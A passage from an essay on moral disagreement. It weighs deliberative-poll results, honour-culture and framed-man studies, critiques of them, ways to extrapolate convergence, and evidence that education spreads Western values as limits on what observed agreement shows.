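List and colleagues measured the first kind of agreement by the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit one line. In the example, that share rises from two thirds of participants to all of them. It also tended to rise in the real polls, especially on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have learnt most. Substantive agreement did not generally increase.

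This result is easy to miss in a survey that records only which policy people prefer. It could help A and D to govern themselves together, since majority voting is less likely to produce a cycle in which every option loses to some other option. But it gives little reason to think that a longer discussion would bring them to the same view of slaughter.

### Moral or factual disagreement

People may give different verdicts because they believe different things about the world. Suppose 90% of people in community A and 30% in community D believe that slaughter hurts pigs badly. In both communities, 80% of those who believe this condemn slaughter, as do 10% of those who don't believe it. Then 73% of A and 31% of D condemn slaughter, a gap of 42 points that disappears when we compare people with the same belief about pain.

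Researchers can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by comparing people who share the relevant factual beliefs, or by giving everyone a case that states the facts. Neither method is perfect. People in D may like bacon and so have persuaded themselves that pigs feel little, and someone who reads that a pig in a story feels no pain may not quite believe it.

The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias think some moral disagreements would survive such tests. Fitzpatrick describes their two main examples. In the first, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen found that white Southerners in the United States were more likely than white Northerners to call a man's violent response to an insult "extremely justified". They attributed this to a "culture of honour", in which men have to protect their reputation for strength.

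Nisbett and Cohen also contacted employers about fictitious job applicants. One had killed a man in a brawl after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Another had stolen a car when his family badly needed money. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than to the thief, while Northern employers treated both applicants alike. Doris and Plakias argue that neither group of employers is irrational or biased by self-interest, and that both groups seem to agree about what counts as an insult.

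In the second example, the authorities in a town frame an innocent man for murder to prevent a riot in which many people would die. In an unpublished study by Kaiping Peng and others, American students of European descent tended to say this was wrong, while Chinese students tended to say it was right. The two groups did not differ significantly in their answers to factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer and whether the riots would cause suffering. They might still have disagreed about other facts, such as whether the authorities could keep the frame-up secret.

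Critics doubt that these disagreements are as deep as they look. Southerners may forgive violence more readily without thinking it more permissible. The Chinese students tended to blame the townspeople for the innocent man's punishment, which suggests that they cared about what happened to him. Fitzpatrick thinks both groups may value individual liberty and social harmony but weigh them differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results suggest also checking whether the gap between two groups is larger than the change that rewording produces within one of them.

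Fitzpatrick mainly objects that the participants had probably not done much moral inquiry. On the psychological theory he adopts, most moral judgements are fast, automatic reactions that people seldom examine. Someone who grew up with norms of honour may approve of a punch without ever asking whether those norms are justified. If inquiry means seeking reflective equilibrium, we can infer little from a disagreement between such reactions about whether people would still disagree after inquiry. Robson (2022), in *Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement*, adds that answers to the case of the framed man show partiality and other defects that ideal judges would not have.

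This is a good reason not to treat the studies as proof that people would disagree under ideal conditions, but it does not show that they would agree. Doris and Plakias can also point to disagreement among people who have inquired for much longer, as the philosopher Brian Leiter does when he cites the long history of disagreement among moral philosophers. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, many respondents on both sides of the question about meat must have known the main arguments.

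### Ideal conditions and shared influence

Nobody has observed people under ideal conditions, so any estimate of idealised convergence has to extrapolate. Suppose A and D are 40 percentage points apart on slaughter before a discussion, about 30 apart after one day and 25 after two. The formula 20 + 20 × 0.5ⁿ, where n is the number of days, gives 40, 30 and 25, and implies that the gap will never fall below 20. The formula 40 / (1 + 0.3n) gives 40, 31 and 25, and implies that the gap will shrink towards zero. An ordinary survey could not show which formula was right after two days. By the tenth day they predict gaps of 20 and 10, but few people would stay in a discussion that long.

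Even ten days of discussion would leave out much of what ideal conditions are supposed to include, such as knowledge that nobody yet has. Researchers could still learn something by measuring disagreement repeatedly as conditions improve. If disagreement stopped shrinking while people continued to learn, that would count against expecting full agreement, though a new argument might start it shrinking again.

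The changes we observe may have the wrong causes. In *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries*, White and Muthukrishna (2026) used World Values Survey answers from 268,992 people in 95 countries to compare those with more and less education. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. More educated people were closer to Western countries in values, beliefs and behaviour, but not detectably closer to China, Russia or India. People with higher incomes did not show the same pattern.

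According to LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026), more educated people were significantly closer culturally to the United States than less educated people were in 70% of the countries surveyed. Muthukrishna's explanation is that school systems around the world still reflect their Western origins. Another possibility is that education helps people reason well and that good reasoning leads to these values. The survey results fit both explanations, because almost everyone with a higher education had one influenced by the West. Agreement between graduates in Nairobi and New York is therefore weaker evidence of moral truth than agreement between people who reached their views independently.

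The growing differences between countries could also come from political influence. Jackson and Medvedev mention the theory that governments in developing countries promote a distinct national identity in response to globalisation. If Pakistanis came to value obedience more because politicians presented it as a defence against the West, we would learn little from the change about what they would think after free and informed reflection. Researchers could learn more by following the same people over many years and recording what they studied, whom they argued with and which arguments changed their minds. They cannot do this with the World Values Survey, because it interviews different people in each round.
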